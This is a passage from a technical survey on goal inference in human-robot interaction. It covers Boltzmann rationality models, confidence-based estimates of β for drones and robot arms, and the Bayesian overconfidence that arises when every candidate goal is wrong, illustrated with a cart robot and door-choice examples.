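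A fairer test used paths made by five people. Three-quarters of the way through, the planning model ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% in a task where people spelled words with blocks. This is good evidence that the model can handle human behaviour, but an agent that treated every goal except the top-ranked one as safe to block would be wrong in more than a fifth of cases. The model can also give one goal a high probability after only a few actions, because it assumes that people's planning is partly random but their actions are deliberate.

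### Wrong goals and slips of the hand

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extended the model to include two other kinds of mistake, temporarily pursuing a garbled version of a goal and carrying out an unintended action. For example, someone who wants to spell "pear" with blocks might stack "paer" first. Human observers recognised the intended word as soon as all four letters were in the stack, before the person corrected the order.

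The clearest difference from the Boltzmann model came when a person locked themselves out. They wanted a red gem behind two doors and used a key on the first door without collecting the other keys they needed. When that door opened, observers became confident the person wanted the red gem, although they could see the person would never get it. At the same moment, the Boltzmann model lowered the probability of the red gem and raised that of the yellow gem, the only one still reachable without a key.

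An assistant using the Boltzmann model would therefore be most likely to dismiss the red gem as the person's goal just when the person needed a spare key. It would treat the person's inability to reach the gem as evidence that they had never wanted it.

These experiments had more participants than the pilot, with 18 people in the maze analysis and 27 in the spelling one. Across 16 maze paths, the extended model's probabilities correlated with people's judgements at 0.87. It did slightly worse than the simpler noise models on paths where the only mistakes were unintended actions, the one kind of mistake those models describe.

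### When one direction contains more routes

The Boltzmann model can also go wrong when the person makes no mistakes. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who can walk around an obstacle on the left or on the right. With one equally good path on each side, the model gives "left" a probability of 0.5. Adding two more paths on the right, almost identical to the first, lowers the probability of "left" to 0.25, because the model now divides the probability equally among four paths. Yet the person still faces essentially the same choice.

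In open space there are endless slight variations on any route, so this is a common problem. A wide passage contains more of them than a narrow gap does. The proposed alternative, LESS, divides the weight of each path by its total similarity to all the available paths:

P(path) ∝ e^(reward of the path) / (sum of its similarities to all paths)

If the three paths on the right count as fully similar to one another and the left path resembles none of them, each right-hand path receives a third of its former weight, so the probability of "left" returns to 0.5.

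To test this, the researchers showed one group of online participants a left path and a right path of equal length, and 47.5% chose left. A second group of 37 people saw two extra paths on the right, and 41% of them chose left. Based on the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted that 23% of the second group would choose left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The result contradicts the Boltzmann prediction. It is consistent with LESS, but the standard error with so few people is about eight points, so the study could have missed a modest effect of the extra paths.

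The same error affects inferences about goals. Suppose the colleague has to pass a table on the way to door A or B. Door A has one good route on each side of the table, while door B has one on the left and three nearly identical ones on the right. The Boltzmann model gives a left turn a probability of 1/2 if the goal is A and 1/4 if it is B, so one left turn raises the probability of A from 50% to 67%. Under LESS, the probability stays at 50%. With the Boltzmann model, seven left turns would take the probability of B below the robot's 1% threshold, even if people going to B turn left just as often as people going to A.

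The cost-based formula avoids this problem because it compares only the lowest-cost plan that fits the observations with the lowest-cost plan that does not, but it has the opposite weakness. Ramírez and Geffner give the example of four plans of equal cost, only one of which matches what the person did. Their formula gives the observation a probability of 50%, while an even choice among the plans would give 25%. The 25% figure is better if the four plans are really different, but 50% is closer to how people choose if the other three are near-copies of one another. A designer therefore has to know which plans people regard as different to set the likelihood correctly.

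### Learning the habits of a particular person

Masters and Vered (2021) point out in *What's the Context?* that a person who acts sensibly by their own costs can look irrational, because recognisers usually judge efficiency by the observer's costs. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) simulates this by having the person take the best route on a private map of costs.

A recogniser can instead learn how people behave when they pursue each goal. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who leaves home for either a grocery store to the northeast or a workplace to the southeast. Going north first or east first gets them to the store equally fast, but they always go north first because they like the park there. If they set off east one morning, a recogniser that assumes only that people take efficient routes rates both destinations equally likely, while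 one that has learned this person's habits infers that they are going to work.

GRAIL trains a separate model for each candidate goal on examples of people or agents pursuing it, then picks the goal whose model best predicts the new actions. The researchers used the F1 score, which penalises both missed goals and false identifications and has a maximum of 1. In a simulated version of the park example, every variant of GRAIL scored 1 when given between 20% and 40% of a path, while an older recogniser trained to find efficient paths scored between 0.3 and 0.5. With six possible goals and needless turns added to the paths, the simplest variant of GRAIL scored 0.84 after 30% of the path and the older recogniser scored 0.57. On perfectly efficient paths, the older recogniser did better, scoring 0.87 against 0.79.

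The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the same artificial habit produced both the training and the test paths. GRAIL also needs examples for every goal, which a considerate agent will rarely have for a bystander it has just met. Its scores are not calibrated probabilities, so the cart robot could not compare them with its 1% threshold. The method in *More than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) needs less information about the individual. It estimates a person's memory limits from fewer than 100 steps of behaviour, though so far only in simulation.

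### The price of a short detour

Suppose the colleague wants door B but has left their keycard on a table near A. They enter, again 10 steps from each door, and take three steps towards A to fetch it. The whole walk would be 10 steps if they continued to A and 16 if they turned back to B. With β = 1, the 2010 formula gives B a probability of 0.5%, and the formula with the rationality measure gives it 0.25%, because the walk so far has been perfectly efficient for A. Both figures are below 1%, so the robot leaves the cart in front of B.

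The colleague picks up the card and turns round. Three steps later they are back where they started, and both formulas again give each door 50%, but the cart is still in front of B. The robot saved 1 unit of effort but left the colleague 100 units worse off.

If everyone who wants A begins with those three steps, blocking B is justified only if fewer than about one in 100 of the people who want B would begin the same way. If one in ten would, because they forget things or plan only a few steps ahead, the probability of B is 9% and blocking it loses an expected 9 units to save 1. The formula with the rationality measure gives a proportion of about one in 400. That estimate comes from setting β to 1, not from counting how often people go back for a keycard.

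## A drone and a pedestrian who avoids an unseen spill

The cart robot would not need to fix β at 1 if it could estimate β from how the colleague walks. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) did this for a small quadcopter drone crossing a room while a person walked through it. The drone's model assumed that the person would take the shortest path to a goal. In one test, the person walked around spilt coffee on that path, but the model did not include the spill and so could not explain the detour.

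The person is a bystander, and the drone could take away their safe way through the room. The study counted a collision whenever the drone entered a 30-centimetre square centred on the person, at any height. The person walked at about 1 metre per second and the drone flew at no more than 0.25 metres per second in any direction, so the drone could not rely on dodging at the last moment.

### Updating β after every step

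Researchers usually treat β as a measure of how rational a person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as a measure of how well the drone's model explains the person's behavior at the moment, so they call it model confidence. Someone who walks around a spill is behaving sensibly, and a low β means only that the model does not account for the spill.

The drone keeps a probability b(β) for each of about ten candidate values, spread over a logarithmic scale. After each observed step it applies Bayes' rule:

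new b(β) ∝ b(β) × P(step | β)

The Boltzmann model supplies P(step | β). It gives a step a higher value when the whole walk to the goal, starting with that step, is shorter. The rationality measure of Masters and Sardina also lowered β after wasted effort, but it used a fixed formula, whereas here each candidate value of β is weighted by how well it predicts each step.

Two candidates are enough to show how this works. Suppose the person can step one metre in any of eight directions and the goal is far away. A step at 45° to the goal lengthens the walk by about 0.29 metres, and a step at 90° lengthens it by 1 metre. The model then gives these probabilities:

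| Direction of the step | β = 10 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the goal | 90% | 13% |
| 45° to the left | 4.8% | 13% |
| 90° to the left | 0.004% | 12% |

The person has been walking straight, and the drone gives β = 10 a probability of 95%. Then they step 90° to the left. The drone multiplies the probability of each β by the probability of that step under it. This gives 0.95 × 0.000041, or about 0.00004, for β = 10, and 0.05 × 0.125, or about 0.006, for β = 0.05. After rescaling, β = 10 has a probability of 0.6% and β = 0.05 has 99.4%. A gentler swerve has less effect, and it would take three steps in a row at 45° to bring β = 10 down from 95% to 50%.

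The change in β also changes what the drone expects next. Before the person stepped sideways, the drone gave such a step a probability of 0.6%. Afterwards, it gave another one a probability of 12%. A drone with β fixed at 10 would keep the probability at 0.004%, however often the person stepped sideways.

A low β is therefore a sign that the listed goals explain the pedestrian's behaviour badly. A β close to zero makes every step about equally likely, so it fits any behaviour moderately well and becomes the most probable value when higher values fit worse. The drone's predictions then spread out over the room, and it leaves more space.

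The same update works when the drone is also unsure of the goal, except that it then keeps a probability for every combination of goal and β. Fisac and colleagues illustrate this with a person who visits two listed goals and then heads for an unlisted one. The drone's predictions are narrow on the first two legs and spread out on the third. The probabilities of the two goals still add up to 100%, but most of the probability is now on low values of β, so neither goal has much influence on the predictions.

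### Forgetting old steps

A drone that remembered everything would be slow to detect a problem. In the example, each straight step multiplies the odds in favour of β = 10 by about 7, so ten straight steps would take them from even to roughly 240 million to one. The sideways step divides the odds by about 3,000, still leaving them at 78,000 to one. The person would have to step sideways three times before the odds turned against β = 10.

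Fisac and colleagues avoid this by assuming that β can change during the walk. Between observations, the drone moves its probabilities slightly towards an even split, so that old steps gradually lose their influence. Suppose it replaces 5% of its belief with an even split before each step. The probability of β = 10 is then at most 97.5% when the next step arrives, and one sideways step lowers it to about 1%, however long the person had been walking straight. The drawback is that the drone can never become completely sure of a correct model.

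### From β to a flight path

The drone uses its belief about β to predict where the person might be at each future moment. At each step, it spreads probability from each place to the places the person could reach next, and it averages over the candidate values of β. The planner rejects any point on a path where the predicted chance of a collision is above 1%. It treats the drone as filling a box big enough to cover the farthest that wind or other disturbances could push it from the planned path.

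The figure happens to match the cart robot's threshold, but the drone's designers chose it directly and did not derive it from costs.

### Forty-eight recorded walks

Fisac and colleagues used motion capture to record 48 walks by 16 people, 16 walks in each of three environments. They then replayed each walk in a simulation with a drone under three conditions: β fixed at 10, β fixed at 0.05, and β inferred. They measured how close the drone came to the person and how long it took to reach its destination.

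In the first environment, people walked straight to a goal the drone knew about. All three drones performed about equally well, so inferring β did no harm when the model was right.

In the second, people had to walk around the spill. The drone that inferred β generally kept a greater distance than the other two and also arrived sooner. It may have managed both because a drone that detects the detour early can make one small adjustment instead of a late, large one.

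The drone with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people than the one that inferred β, which is harder to explain because a low β is supposed to make a drone cautious. The reason may be that at β = 0.05, the model predicts that the person will wander, changing direction at almost every step. In the eight-direction example, the probability that they will be three metres further along the direct route after three steps is only 0.2%, compared with 74% at β = 10. A drone with a 1% threshold would treat that place as free. With a low β, a drone therefore leaves more room close to the person but can leave too little further along their route.

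In the third environment, people walked in a triangle, first to two listed goals and then back to the start, which was an unlisted goal. All three drones kept about the same distance from the people, so inferring β showed no safety benefit, but the drone that inferred it was several seconds faster than the others.

### How much this says about safety

The study is good evidence that inferring β is better than fixing it at either extreme. A fixed value between the extremes, such as 1, might have done nearly as well, but Fisac and colleagues did not test one.

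The experiments are much weaker evidence that the drone meets its 1% collision limit. Even 48 flights without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 6%, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 collision-free flights. The experiments also did not test whether the drone's predicted probabilities were calibrated.

The drone's estimate of the risk is too low by design. Computing the chance of a collision over a whole flight is slow, so the drone uses the chance at the single most dangerous moment. Suppose the person might take any one of five routes that cross the drone's path, each at a different moment and each with a probability of 0.9%. The total risk is 4.5%, but the drone computes 0.9% and accepts the path. Fisac and colleagues reply that the drone keeps replanning and can change course as the risk becomes clearer. Replanning is a reasonable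 answer for a drone, but not for a robot that has already parked a cart.

The people in the recordings also could not react to the drone, and its model does not include any such reaction. Fisac and colleagues argue that real people would tend to avoid a collision, which should make the drone safer. But someone who dodges can step into the path the drone has just chosen. The researchers also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration.

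Inferring β can help with much more complicated models of behaviour. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applied it to a neural network that predicts how other drivers will move. In one scenario, a car started to cross an intersection out of turn while the cars around it stayed behind the stop line. The network predicted that this car would stay put as well, because the others were stationary. A self-driving car was approaching at 21 metres per second. Its confidence estimate for the network fell as soon as the other car moved, and it detected a possible collision 47.8 metres before the stop line, or 2.3 seconds away. Without the confidence estimate, it detected the danger at 5.8 metres, less than 0.3 seconds away, and crashed despite braking as hard as it could.

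### Other ways to guard against a wrong model

An agent can also rely less on exact probabilities. In *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion*, Bansal, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019) consider a person who walks straight between the only two goals on a robot's list. Their robot sorts the person's possible actions into likely and unlikely ones, treats all the likely ones as equally possible, and keeps clear of everywhere the person could reach by them. This makes the robot less sensitive to errors in the probabilities, and it needs less space than a robot that guards against everything a person could physically do. But it still ignores the actions it classed as unlikely, so it could fail to leave room for the right-angled step in the drone example.

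A robot can also wait before it trusts its belief. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculate the longest time a robot might need to reach 90% confidence in the right goal. They simulated a self-driving car turning left while an oncoming car either turned or went straight. The self-driving car at first prepared for both possibilities, then committed to a plan for one.

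When the robot car committed after a third of a second, having started with no preference between the two possibilities, the smallest gap between the cars averaged −0.76 metres, meaning they overlapped. When it waited for the calculated time, the gap averaged 0.55 metres. Guarding against both possibilities throughout gave a gap of 0.73 metres, but left the car 6.9 metres from its destination on average, compared with 3.4 metres when it waited and then committed. The calculation assumes that the oncoming driver will make one of the two listed manoeuvres. If the driver intended a third, waiting would never make the robot confident of the right one.

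### Busier rooms

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest direct test of the method. A wheeled robot patrolled a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres while up to five people walked between assigned places. For each person, the robot kept a joint belief over five values of β and up to 21 goals. A graphics processor let it update its predictions for one person about 125 times a second.

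At first the robot was too cautious, because the predictions for all these people covered most of the free space. Lu and colleagues added a rule that people standing still will not suddenly move fast. This freed some space, but it gave almost no probability to sudden starts, which are common. Lu and colleagues also reset the robot's belief to even probabilities whenever someone left a goal, which is a more abrupt form of forgetting than the drone's.

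The robot then moved among the people at an average of 0.7 metres per second in one experiment and at up to 1.1 in another. It had some near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. They also noticed that people often changed course in response to the robot, which the model did not allow for. The planner penalised paths only where the predicted chance of a collision reached 10%, ten times the drone's limit. The study shows that the method can run fast enough for a crowded room, but it does not show that the method made the room safer, because it did not compare inferred β with a fixed value.

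In *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025) have the robot infer whether a person is trying to avoid it, rather than assume that people ignore it. They call this variable β too, but it is either 0 or 1 and does not measure confidence in the model. To guard against surprises, the robot in their simulations instead assumes that the person acts at random half of the time. Each of the 25 possible movements therefore always has a probability of at least 2%, so the robot never rules any of them out.

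Many systems still do not estimate β as they run. The cursor-control system in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* keeps its fitted value of β even when a user's movements match none of its targets.

### Why spreading out is not enough for the cart robot

The drone benefits from a low β because it predicts where the person will be. When its predictions spread out, they also cover places on the way to goals that are missing from its list. The cart robot predicts only which listed door the colleague wants. Suppose the colleague is heading for door C, which is not on the list. Their steps fit neither A nor B, so β falls to zero. The probabilities of A and B return to 50% each, while C stays at zero. The robot now has good reason to keep both A and B clear, so it leaves the cart in front of C.

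If the robot lost confidence, it would therefore block the one door the colleague needs. To avoid this, it must treat a low β as a reason to do something else, such as wait or ask.

### A robot arm that people push

Bobu and colleagues worked out what a robot could do instead. Their robot arm carries a cup to a table, and a person can push it to correct the way it moves. The arm has to infer an objective, θ, which is a set of weights on features such as the cup's distance from the table or from a laptop. The person may care about something that is not among the features, such as keeping the cup upright. The arm keeps a joint belief over objectives and β, and updates it after each demonstration or push:

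new b(θ, β) ∝ b(θ, β) × P(human input | θ, β)

For each objective, the arm then finds the most probable value of β. If that value is below a threshold for every objective, none of them explains what the person did. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the arm should then stop and ask for clarification if it is doing a task with the person. If it is working on its own near the person, it can ignore the correction and carry on with its original plan.

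Ignoring a push is harmless only if the original plan is acceptable to the person. Someone who pushes a robot arm because hot coffee is about to spill has given the robot important information, even if the robot cannot identify it.

Twelve people first demonstrated by hand how the arm should move the cup. Bobu and colleagues used 19 possible objectives and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, which was a feature, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the right objective. When they tried to keep it away from their bodies, which was not a feature, the probabilities spread over all the objectives, and the lowest values of β were the most probable.

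This calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm. For pushes, the arm therefore estimates β from how efficient the push was:

β = k / (2λ × (size of the push² − size of the smallest sufficient push²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, λ is the weight given to effort, and the smallest sufficient push is the gentlest one that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, which gives a high β. Someone who turns the cup upright may also lower it a little, but this is an inefficient way to lower it, so β is low. The arm uses earlier pushes whose purpose was known to convert β into a probability that its features explain the push. When this probability is low, the arm learns less from the push, but in practice does not ignore it entirely.

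Another 12 people took part in the main user study. In two tasks the arm carried the cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the arm's model included the relevant feature in one task but not in the other. Each person tried an arm that estimated β and one that kept it fixed.

When the feature was missing, the arm that estimated β ended up significantly closer to the desired movement (p = 0.001), and its weights changed less along the way (p = 0.0025). When the arm had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the methods. Participants also reported less unintended learning with estimated β (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of how well the arm completed the task (p = 0.35) and understood what they wanted (p = 0.46) did not differ significantly.

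These ratings fit what the method does. It prevents wrong inferences, but the arm still cannot learn to hold a cup upright if it has no feature for the cup's angle. Ten of the 12 participants had a technical background, and each task had one preset correct result, so the study provides little evidence about people with vaguer goals.

### Giving back control

A remotely steered robot arm can do less when β is low. In *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021) built a simulated arm that combines the user's commands with its own. It estimates β for each task on its list and picks the most likely task. The user's share of control is 1/β, capped at 100%, so the arm adds no commands of its own unless β is above 1.

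In one test, the user steered towards a goal that was not on the arm's list. The probability of one listed goal quickly rose to nearly 100%, because that goal fitted the movement better than the others did. An arm that shared control according to this probability would have taken over completely and gone to the wrong place. The estimates of β stayed low for all the listed goals, so the user kept full control.

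Eleven people then tried the system with keyboard controls. When their task was missing from the arm's list, they made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys than with an arm that assumed β = 1 and helped more as it got closer to its predicted goal. Their results were about the same as with no assistance, as one would expect when the arm reduces its help. After five demonstrations of each new task, the arm could add it to its list, and its help then reduced people's effort.

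*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a more recent attempt to make such demonstrations more useful. A real robot arm tells people which features it has misunderstood when it asks for new demonstrations, so they don't have to work out the problem from its movements.

### When the wrong explanation fits

These responses all depend on β falling when the list is incomplete. Bobu and colleagues say the main limit of their method is that if a wrong hypothesis explains a person's behaviour fairly well, the robot treats the remaining mismatch as ordinary noise.

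This happened in one of their tests, where people again tried to keep the cup away from their body, but from a different starting position. Some of their movements also took the cup well clear of the laptop. The arm's model did not include the body, so it inferred with high confidence that these people wanted to protect the laptop. β stayed low for people who took a more direct path past the laptop. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) reduces this kind of ambiguity by letting people move objects while the robot's motion stays the same, so that only the object that moved can account for the difference.

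Listing more possible goals makes it less likely that the true one is missing, but harder to notice when it is. In the eight-direction example with only one listed goal, a step 90° away from it was about 22,000 times less probable than a straight one at β = 10, which made the drone doubt its model. Now suppose the list contains a distant goal in each of the eight directions. Whichever way the person walks, they are within 22.5° of some goal's direction, and a step 22.5° off is still about half as probable as a perfectly aimed one at the same β. The drone would stay confident in its model even if the person were heading for none of these goals.

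Inferring β can make a robot more overconfident even when the true goal is among those it considers. The colleague who fetched a keycard before going to door B began with three perfectly efficient steps towards A. Each step would fit the robot's model, so its estimate of β would rise. Further steps would then count as stronger evidence for A, and the robot would become more certain of A than it was with β fixed at 1.

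The alarm can also go off by mistake. Zurek and colleagues note that a very clumsy user with a listed goal can look like someone with an unlisted one. The arm would then stop helping the person who needed it most.

Bobu and colleagues expect more varied evidence to help, because a wrong hypothesis that explains one demonstration is unlikely to explain them all. When they combined the 12 demonstrations from the laptop test, the direct paths made the arm less confident in the laptop explanation, although that explanation remained somewhat more probable than the others. The cart robot lacks such varied evidence because it sees only one walk by one colleague.

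## Repeated evidence when every candidate goal is wrong

Watching the colleague for longer would help the cart robot if the colleague's goal were on its list. If every goal on the list is wrong, more watching can make the robot nearly certain of one of them by chance alone.

Evolutionary biologists ran into this problem when they used Bayes' rule to reconstruct family trees of species from DNA. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, recount that the first such calculation gave one tree for five species of great apes a probability of 0.9999, from only 739 DNA positions. Probabilities of 100% later became so common that researchers usually print only the lower ones. Some of this certainty must be misplaced, because biologists can get a conflicting tree by changing which species they include, or by analysing proteins instead of the DNA that encodes them.

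Each candidate tree comes with a model of how DNA changes over time. These models are always simplifications, so every candidate is wrong as a description of the data, even the one with the true tree.

### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

Yang and Zhu's simplest example is a fair coin. A statistician considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time, and gives each a probability of 50%. The two are equally wrong, so the tosses give no reason to prefer either. Yet in 73% of experiments, one hypothesis has a probability above 99% after 1,000 tosses. After a million tosses, this happens in more than 99% of experiments.

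Yang and Zhu classify comparisons between equally good or equally bad hypotheses by what happens to the probabilities as data accumulate.

| Label | Hypotheses | Probability of one hypothesis in a very large dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Identical or overlapping | Settles at a sensible value, such as 50% |
| Bad | Different, but their best-fitting versions make the same predictions | Varies between datasets and can fall anywhere from 0 to 100% |
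| Ugly | Equally wrong, and their best-fitting versions make different predictions | Close to 0 in half of datasets and close to 100% in the other half |

Yang and Zhu's "bad" example is a fair weighing balance. One hypothesis is that it has an unknown bias to the left, and the other is that the bias is to the right. Both allow biases arbitrarily close to zero, so they end up predicting the same measurements. Yang and Zhu consider this fairly harmless, because anyone who looks at the estimated bias will see that it is close to zero whichever hypothesis is favored. There is no such clue in the coin example, which is an "ugly" case.

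They also simulated DNA from a tree in which four species branch from a single point, and compared three trees that each pair the species differently. None of the three is better than the others. The analysis wrongly assumed that all DNA positions change at the same rate. With enough data, it gave one of the three trees a probability near 100%, and which one depended on chance.

In another simulation, one of the three trees was true, but only a very short branch distinguished it from the others. The analysis made the same wrong assumption. Yang and Zhu generated 1,000 datasets of each size.

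| DNA positions | True tree below 1% | A wrong tree above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% of datasets | 3.8% of datasets |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |
| 100,000 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 0% | 0% |

The true tree wins in the end, but going from 1,000 positions to 10,000 made false certainty about four times as common.

### The cart robot's random walk

Suppose the colleague is going to door C, which lies between A and B and is not on the robot's list. Each step drifts a little to one side and is equally likely to look like a step toward A or a step toward B. Under the robot's usual model, each step toward A adds ln 2 to the log-odds of A against B, and each step toward B subtracts ln 2.

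After n steps, the log-odds equal ln 2 times the surplus of steps toward A. That surplus is a random walk. Its average is zero, but its typical size is about √n, so it tends to move away from zero even though nothing pushes it in either direction. A surplus of seven gives odds of 128 to 1, which is enough to pass 99%. The chance that one of the two doors has passed 99% depends on how long the robot has watched:

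| Steps | A or B above 99% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 82% |
| 10,000 | 94% |

These figures describe the robot's belief at the last step. An agent that acts as soon as it is sure does worse, because it can act on a temporary swing in its belief. Within 100 steps, the robot's belief in one door or the other passes 99% at some point in about 90% of runs, and on average this takes 49 steps.

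A sharper model speeds this up. With β = 3, each step multiplies the odds by about 20, so a surplus of two steps is enough. After ten steps, one door has a probability above 99% in 75% of runs.

The same steps that make the robot sure of A can show that A is wrong. Suppose 54 of 100 steps were toward A. The surplus is eight, so the odds are 256 to 1 and A has a probability of 99.6%. But under the model, a colleague who wanted A would take about 67 steps toward it, and would take 54 or fewer in less than 1% of runs. The 99.6% doesn't reflect this, because Bayes' rule only compares A with B. Yang and Zhu note that statisticians can check separately whether a model could plausibly have produced the data. They add that an older test, which assumes each hypothesis in turn is true, should reject all of them in an "ugly" comparison.

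Yang and Zhu also discuss whether to blame the method or the user, who left the true hypothesis off the list. Adding the true hypothesis does help. If door C had been on the robot's list from the start, with the same prior as A and B and an even chance of a step either way, then after those 100 steps C would have had a probability of 96% and A only 4%. But the user has to know about C to add it. Yang and Zhu reply that even the elaborate models biologists have developed over three decades are still wrong, and that a good method should not be so sensitive to such errors.

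### When one wrong goal fits slightly better

Two wrong goals will rarely fit equally badly. Statisticians measure how badly a hypothesis fits with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(goal) = Σ P(step) × ln [P(step) / P(step | goal)]

Here P(step) is the true probability of each kind of step, and the sum is over all kinds. D is zero if the goal predicts the true probabilities exactly and grows as its predictions get worse. On average, each step changes the log-odds of A against B by D(B) − D(A).

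When the colleague's steps are evenly split, D is 0.059 for both doors and the average change is zero. Suppose C is slightly nearer to A, so that 55% of steps look "toward A". Then D is 0.029 for A and 0.099 for B, and each step adds an average of 0.069 to the log-odds of A. The average total gain grows in proportion to n, while the random fluctuations grow with √n. After 100 steps the two are about the same size, and the robot is more than 99% confident in A in 62% of runs, more than 99% confident in B in 4%, and undecided in the rest. After 1,000 steps it is more than 99% confident in A in 99.8% of runs, although the colleague has wanted C throughout.

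This agrees with a general result in Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). Under certain conditions, as data accumulate, the posterior becomes confined to the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth. Which hypotheses these are depends on the true process, the model and the prior. If there is more than one, their probabilities need not converge to fixed values, as the coin illustrates.

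Berk's result assumed independent observations, and a person's steps are seldom independent. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, extended it to data with complicated dependencies, provided that each hypothesis's fit per observation settles to a steady average and the prior meets some further conditions. A hypothesis then loses probability exponentially, at a rate equal to the difference between its divergence per observation and the smallest such divergence among the hypotheses. A robot whose list lacks the true goal can therefore still become confident in a wrong one, even if it models the dependence between steps correctly.

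*Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) describes what happens when two hypotheses are both wrong and the data do not yet reliably favor the better one. With a large dataset, one of them still ends up with nearly all the probability. The chance that it is the better one depends on the average log-odds divided by their standard deviation. This chance is 50% if the ratio is 0 and 84% if it is 1. Huggins and Miller propose averaging the posterior over resampled copies of the data to make it more stable.

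Yang and Zhu's coin example shows roughly how long this stage can last. The coin is fair, and the two hypotheses are that it lands heads 42% or 60% of the time, so the first is closer to the truth. After 1,000 tosses, the worse hypothesis still has a probability above 99% in 14.8% of experiments, and this happens in more than 1% of experiments for every number of tosses from 36 to 11,611. The problem disappears if the hypotheses are 40% and 42%, which are wrong in the same direction. Doors on opposite sides of a room are more like the first pair, because they are wrong in opposite directions.

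The best-fitting goal may be a poor guide to what the person needs, even after the agent's belief has settled on it. Divergence measures how well a goal predicts someone's steps, not how much harm acting on it would cause. A colleague walking to a desk beside door A looks almost exactly like someone walking to A. A robot certain of A would keep the door clear and might leave the cart in front of the desk.

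Bayesian updating can favour one explanation even when several fit the evidence equally well. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin, 2026) studies this in models with continuously adjustable parameters. In one example, a worker with a stalled career can believe that she has no ability, whatever her circumstances, or that bad circumstances exactly cancel her real ability. Both explanations fit perfectly, but Bayesian updating leads her to conclude that she has no ability, because many combinations of parameters include zero ability and only one gives an exact cancellation. An agent that infers continuous weights on what a person cares about could favour an explanation for the same reason, and its confidence would not be evidence that the explanation is true.

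### Seven steps and one decision

The robot can also become too certain when the true goal is on its list, by counting one decision several times, as it did when the colleague took seven steps around a table. Real walks usually fall somewhere between seven independent steps and a single decision. Suppose that at each step the colleague makes a fresh decision with probability r and otherwise continues in the same direction. A fresh decision favours the right door by 2 to 1, as before. Once the colleague has taken a step toward A, the probability of another is

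(1 − r) + r × 2/3 if they want A, and (1 − r) + r × 1/3 if they want B.

With r = 10%, these come to 96.7% and 93.3%. Each further step toward A multiplies the odds by only 1.04, not by 2.

| Chance of a fresh decision, r | Correct probability of B after seven steps toward A | People heading for B who start this way |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 12% | 3% |
| 10% | 29% | 22% |
| 0% | 33% | 33% |

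A robot that assumes independence computes 0.8% in every row and blocks B. With r = 10%, it blocks B for more than a fifth of the people heading there. It would need to see 113 consecutive steps toward A to justify that decision.

Double counting also makes the random walk spread faster when the true goal is missing. If the colleague is going to C and changes direction only occasionally, steps toward A and steps toward B each come in long stretches. With r = 10%, a robot that assumes the steps are independent is more than 99% confident in one wrong door after 100 steps in nearly 90% of runs, compared with 48% when the steps really are independent.

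Biologists had proposed the same explanation for the overly extreme probabilities their methods give to evolutionary trees. Neighbouring positions in a gene can depend on one another, so treating them as independent exaggerates the evidence. Yang and Zhu doubt that this is the main cause. If it were, the probabilities should be most extreme for DNA that codes for proteins, because the protein's function makes positions interdependent, but they are more extreme for noncoding DNA. This comparison is not decisive, because noncoding DNA also changes faster and so carries more information. Dependence is a much more obvious problem when the evidence is a person's steps across a room.

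### Evidence the agent creates itself

An assistant's own actions can also count as evidence about a person's goal. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that collects keys and opens doors for a person looking for a gem. It assumes that the person has a joint plan in mind for both of them. Both partners' actions would then come from this plan, so an outside observer could learn about the goal from both.

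The assistant's own actions are not evidence of this kind, because it chose them without knowing the plan. If it treats them as evidence, it takes standing still as a sign that the plan required it to stand still, and infers a goal for which the person needs no help. Suppose it considers two equally likely goals. If the person needs no help, the plan has the assistant wait 90% of the time, and if the person needs a door opened, 30% of the time. The assistant is unsure, so it waits. Each turn it waits multiplies the odds of "no help needed" by three, so after five turns it is 99.6% sure. It then has a reason to keep waiting, even if the person is stuck behind a locked door.

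The assistant can correct this by leaving the probability of its own actions out of the product and including only the probability of the person's actions and words. In the notation of causal inference, it conditions on do(action), meaning that it set the action itself, so the action doesn't count as evidence about the person's goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that earlier work on cooperation had used the faulty calculation. They used the corrected one throughout and did not test how often the faulty one goes wrong.

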